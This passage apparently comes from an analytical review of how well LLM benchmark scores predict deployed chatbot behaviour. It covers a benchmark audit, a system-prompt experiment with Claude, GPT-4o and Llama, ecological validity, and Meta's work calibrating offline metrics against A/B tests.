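Testing the model alone gives both tools the same score, so the score can't show which behaviour a clinician will get. Asking the model more questions would not help. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when more than one value of it would fit the data, however much data they collect. Testing M would be enough only if S and C were fixed or made no difference.

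All three changes that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026 were changes to S. Context matters too. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Angelina Wang (2025) had 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini ask benchmark questions from their own accounts. The same question could get markedly different answers in two users' accounts, or in a user's account and a test with no user history.

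The software around a model can make a deployed system better or worse than the model alone. Tool B, from Vishwarupe and colleagues, is more careful than the bare model, and GPT-4o reinforced delusions less on ChatGPT's website than through the API. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that evidence about a model provides only an upper bound for claims about a deployed system.

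### An audit of 16 benchmarks

To find out what benchmarks measure, Vishwarupe and colleagues had two outside coders read the papers and documentation for 16 of them, including MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and a harder version of MMLU. The coders scored each benchmark on eight dimensions, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). The table shows how many benchmarks received each score.

| What the benchmark might measure | Explicitly measured | Partly | Absent |
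|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying an incomplete request | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Letting the user steer how the model works | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Helping the user check the answer | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Keeping track of earlier turns | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Building a shared understanding | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Who does the work of correcting mistakes | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Adapting to the individual user | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Realistic workflow and oversight | 1 | 10 | 5 |

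None of the 16 benchmarks measures whether a reply helps the user check it, for example by citing a source or saying how certain the answer is. A benchmark may have judges and checklists, but these help the tester rather than the user.

Benchmarks built from real users' questions can still fail to test a whole conversation. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations but scores only a single reply. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena but drops the multi-turn conversations, so it scored zero on three dimensions where Chatbot Arena had received partial credit.

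The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores (kappa 0.87). They agreed least on whether a benchmark measures clarification, with a kappa of 0.58 in the main group of 11. High agreement means they applied the definitions consistently, but the researchers chose both the definitions and the benchmarks. Benchmarks outside the sample may also score help with checking. A benchmark could get full marks on all eight dimensions without testing whether a chatbot contradicts itself about its home town.

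### The same instructions for three models

The audit shows which measurements are missing, but not whether including them would change anyone's conclusions. To test this, the team gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout the same 15 medical, legal and technical requests under four system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. Twelve of the requests left out something important, and three were complete. The table gives the average score, from 0 to 2, for how well the responses to the 12 incomplete requests helped the user check the answer.

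| Added instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State uncertainty, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last set of instructions, which concerned checking, raised Claude's score to the maximum on all 12 requests and left GPT-4o's average unchanged. Llama led without added instructions, but Claude led by a wide margin with this set. A developer who tested only the models without added instructions would have picked the wrong one for a product that included the instructions about checking.

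The coders did not see the system prompts or know which one had produced each reply, though a confidence rating and a list of assumptions at the end of a reply are a strong hint. After a first round, they discussed their disagreements on a call, tightened the definitions and scored all 180 transcripts again. Where they still disagreed, the researchers kept the lower score. Agreement on the checking scores was good (kappa between 0.76 and 0.92), but coders who had only the written definitions would probably have agreed less often.

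Claude's rise is too large to be due to chance. The result for GPT-4o is less certain because it rests on only 12 requests per set of instructions. GPT-4o can evidently follow such instructions at least some of the time. In an example conversation that the paper includes from outside the experiment, similar instructions did produce a confidence level, a list of assumptions and ways to check the advice. No real users took part, so the scores measure whether replies contained help with checking, not whether they helped anyone catch a mistake.

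### Content, task and context

A benchmark can differ from public use in several ways. Ecological validity is the extent to which test results predict behaviour in real settings, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* uses Schmuckler's 2001 division of it into three parts. Content validity means that the test's inputs resemble what people write. Task validity means that the system has to do what people need it to do. Context validity means that the test's surroundings, including the software, resemble those of real use.

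The table is a rough sorting of the main failures by what a benchmark usually lacks when it misses them.

| Failure | Validity lacking | Why the benchmark misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Content | The questions avoid the obscure subjects that users ask about. |
| Sycophancy | Content | Nobody in the test describes a quarrel, a bad plan or a delusion. |
| Ignoring or misreading the user | Content | Every request is clear and complete. |
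| Self-contradiction | Task | The chatbot answers once, so it has no earlier statement to contradict. |
| Repetition | Task | The conversation is too short, or the judge sees each conversation separately. |
| Drift of character | Task | The test ends before the character starts to change. |
| Incoherence caused by the serving software | Context | The test runs on different software. |

Some failures belong in more than one row. For example, a system prompt that assigns the chatbot a role is part of the context, but it can also affect the chatbot's character. Sorting the failures is useful mainly because each gap needs a different fix. A developer can improve a benchmark's content by taking questions from real logs, but WildBench shows that this doesn't fix the task. Fixing the task requires longer conversations in which the chatbot writes all its own replies, and fixing the context requires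 testing the product itself.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks have several advantages over public use. They are cheap, anyone with access to the model can repeat them, and two developers can compare their results. They also help isolate causes. For example, repeated tests led Anthropic to the system prompt line that had made Claude worse.

Moritz Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they narrow research, encourage gaming and transfer poorly to the real world. He defends them for how they rank programs, not for the scores they give. His main evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs classify photographs. When researchers rebuilt it with new photographs, the programs' accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but their ranking stayed the same. Hardt reports that the ranking also held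 on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that its makers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, offer a more general defence, borrowed from the theory of psychological tests. A score supports a conclusion only in combination with further assumptions:

measurement + assumptions → conclusion

Broader conclusions from a benchmark score need more assumptions. To conclude that a model would do about as well on new questions of the same kind, a tester must assume that the model did not train on the test and that the questions are a large, fair sample. To conclude that it would also do well on other benchmarks, the tester needs evidence that results are stable across them. Choosing a model by its score also assumes that the score reflects what the chooser values. If the evidence for one assumption is weak, the tester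 can narrow the conclusion, for example by claiming only that one model is better than another.

On this view, the benchmark score is still worth considering, but B = f(M, S, C) is a reason to state assumptions about the software and the users and then check them.

The ImageNet evidence is a limited defence of chatbot benchmarks. *Position* (2025), which opposes giving AI systems tests designed for humans, accepts that benchmarks can rank models reliably, but only when the models are trained on the same data and compared on related tasks. Competing commercial chatbots are not trained on the same data. The ImageNet studies also compare one benchmark with another, so they can't show whether a ranking holds in public use.

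### Scores and people's preferences

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). They ran four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model on 160 benchmarks and paid 2,104 people to compare the models' replies with GPT-3.5's on more than 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. Most benchmark scores correlated strongly with the participants' preferences.

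Exceptions included safety and prompts designed to draw out dishonest or harmful replies, where models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower human ratings. Human ratings for help with language and open-ended factual questions had almost no correlation with most benchmarks.

Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a benchmark that had nothing to do with quality would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching people's ranking exactly, and about seven of 160 such benchmarks would match it by luck. The models also came from one family and differed mainly in size, and any two measures that improve with size will correlate. Google's correlation between Meena's perplexity and its human ratings had a similar weakness. The four-model study is good evidence that benchmarks can track progress within a family, but weak evidence about competing products.

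*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) compared competing models in OpenHands, an open-source programming assistant. The researchers randomly varied the assistant's design in more than 36,000 sessions with about 15,000 users, who could rate its work from one to five stars. Changing the model changed satisfaction by 6% to 8%, while showing users the assistant's plan changed it by about 3%. This supports the defence, because the model mattered more than the software around it. However, the software changes were small, and redesigning the whole assistant might have had a larger effect.

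For two pairs of models, Chen and colleagues compared the differences in score on seven programming benchmarks with the differences in user ratings for similar tasks. The correlation was 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4 against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and −0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-5, but with only seven points, neither is clearly different from zero. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, yet users preferred Claude on four of the seven kinds of task. The largest disagreement was on writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19% on the benchmark and trailed by 18% in the ratings. The evidence is also limited because users rated only about 5% of sessions, and programming is narrower than open-domain conversation.

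### Correcting a known gap

If a test is wrong in a consistent way, its users can measure the error and adjust for it. The best evidence is *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, in which Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) at Meta tried to predict the results of A/B tests of a deployed assistant. They had each version of the assistant reply at 4,832 fixed points in past conversations, and a classifier estimated how likely each reply was to bring the user back within six hours. A formula fitted to earlier A/B tests then combined the classifier's score with three other facts known in advance, including whether the new version used a model from a higher or lower tier.

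The team fixed the formula and then applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments.

| Result of the prediction | Classifier alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| The experiment found no clear effect | 17 | 17 |
| Total predictions | 72 | 75 |

The improvement came almost entirely from one simple correction. In the 35 comparisons between models of different tiers, the classifier got the direction backwards 31 times, and the corrected score was right 33 times. In the 78 comparisons within a tier, the classifier was right 23 times and the corrected score 25 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Meta uses the method mostly for comparisons within a tier, such as choosing between system prompts.

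Longer tests may also help. In an exploratory analysis, Li and colleagues had a simulated user continue each conversation. At the same scoring cost, 250 conversations continued for three turns predicted the experiments better than 1,000 single replies. Predictions were less accurate with eight turns than with three or four, and on a larger set of experiments the benefit of three turns was small enough to be due to chance.

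The method also predicts only engagement, which the researchers distinguish from users' welfare. A person may return within six hours because the first answer was useful or because it was wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues make the same point in reply to the objection that companies already measure their products directly. They argue that figures such as clicks and return visits show whether a product meets the company's goals, which may differ from the user's.

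### Certainty and prediction

The two clinical tools prove that a model's score does not determine how a product behaves. The score may still be informative. Suppose that a product's quality is its model's benchmark score plus an adjustment for its software and users, and that these adjustments are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one model leads another by d points, the chance that it also makes the better product is

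P = Φ(d / (5√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 10-point lead gives a 92% chance, and a 1-point lead gives 56%, hardly better than a coin toss. Rankings in the comparison of APIs with chat websites showed the same pattern.

Requiring predictions to be certain would rule out other kinds of evidence as well as benchmarks. For example, a trial with real users measures one version of the software and one group of people, and either may have changed a month later. An argument against benchmarks therefore has to show that they predict poorly. How well they predict depends on the type of failure and the size of the difference between models.

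The calculation assumes that the adjustment does not depend on the model. That assumption failed in the experiment with added instructions, where the same instructions helped Claude and seemed to hurt Llama. No fixed correction to the bare models' scores would have worked for both. But the remedy was another inexpensive test, with the instructions included. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a similar recommendation. They call benchmarks of single responses a useful and often necessary proxy, and ask researchers to report which software and users a score applies to.

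Their argument is strongest for failures that nobody has measured in public use. Meta could correct its score because it had past predictions to compare with past results. A developer that has never counted self-contradictions in public conversations can't work out a correction, however many benchmark scores it collects, because it has no results to compare them with.
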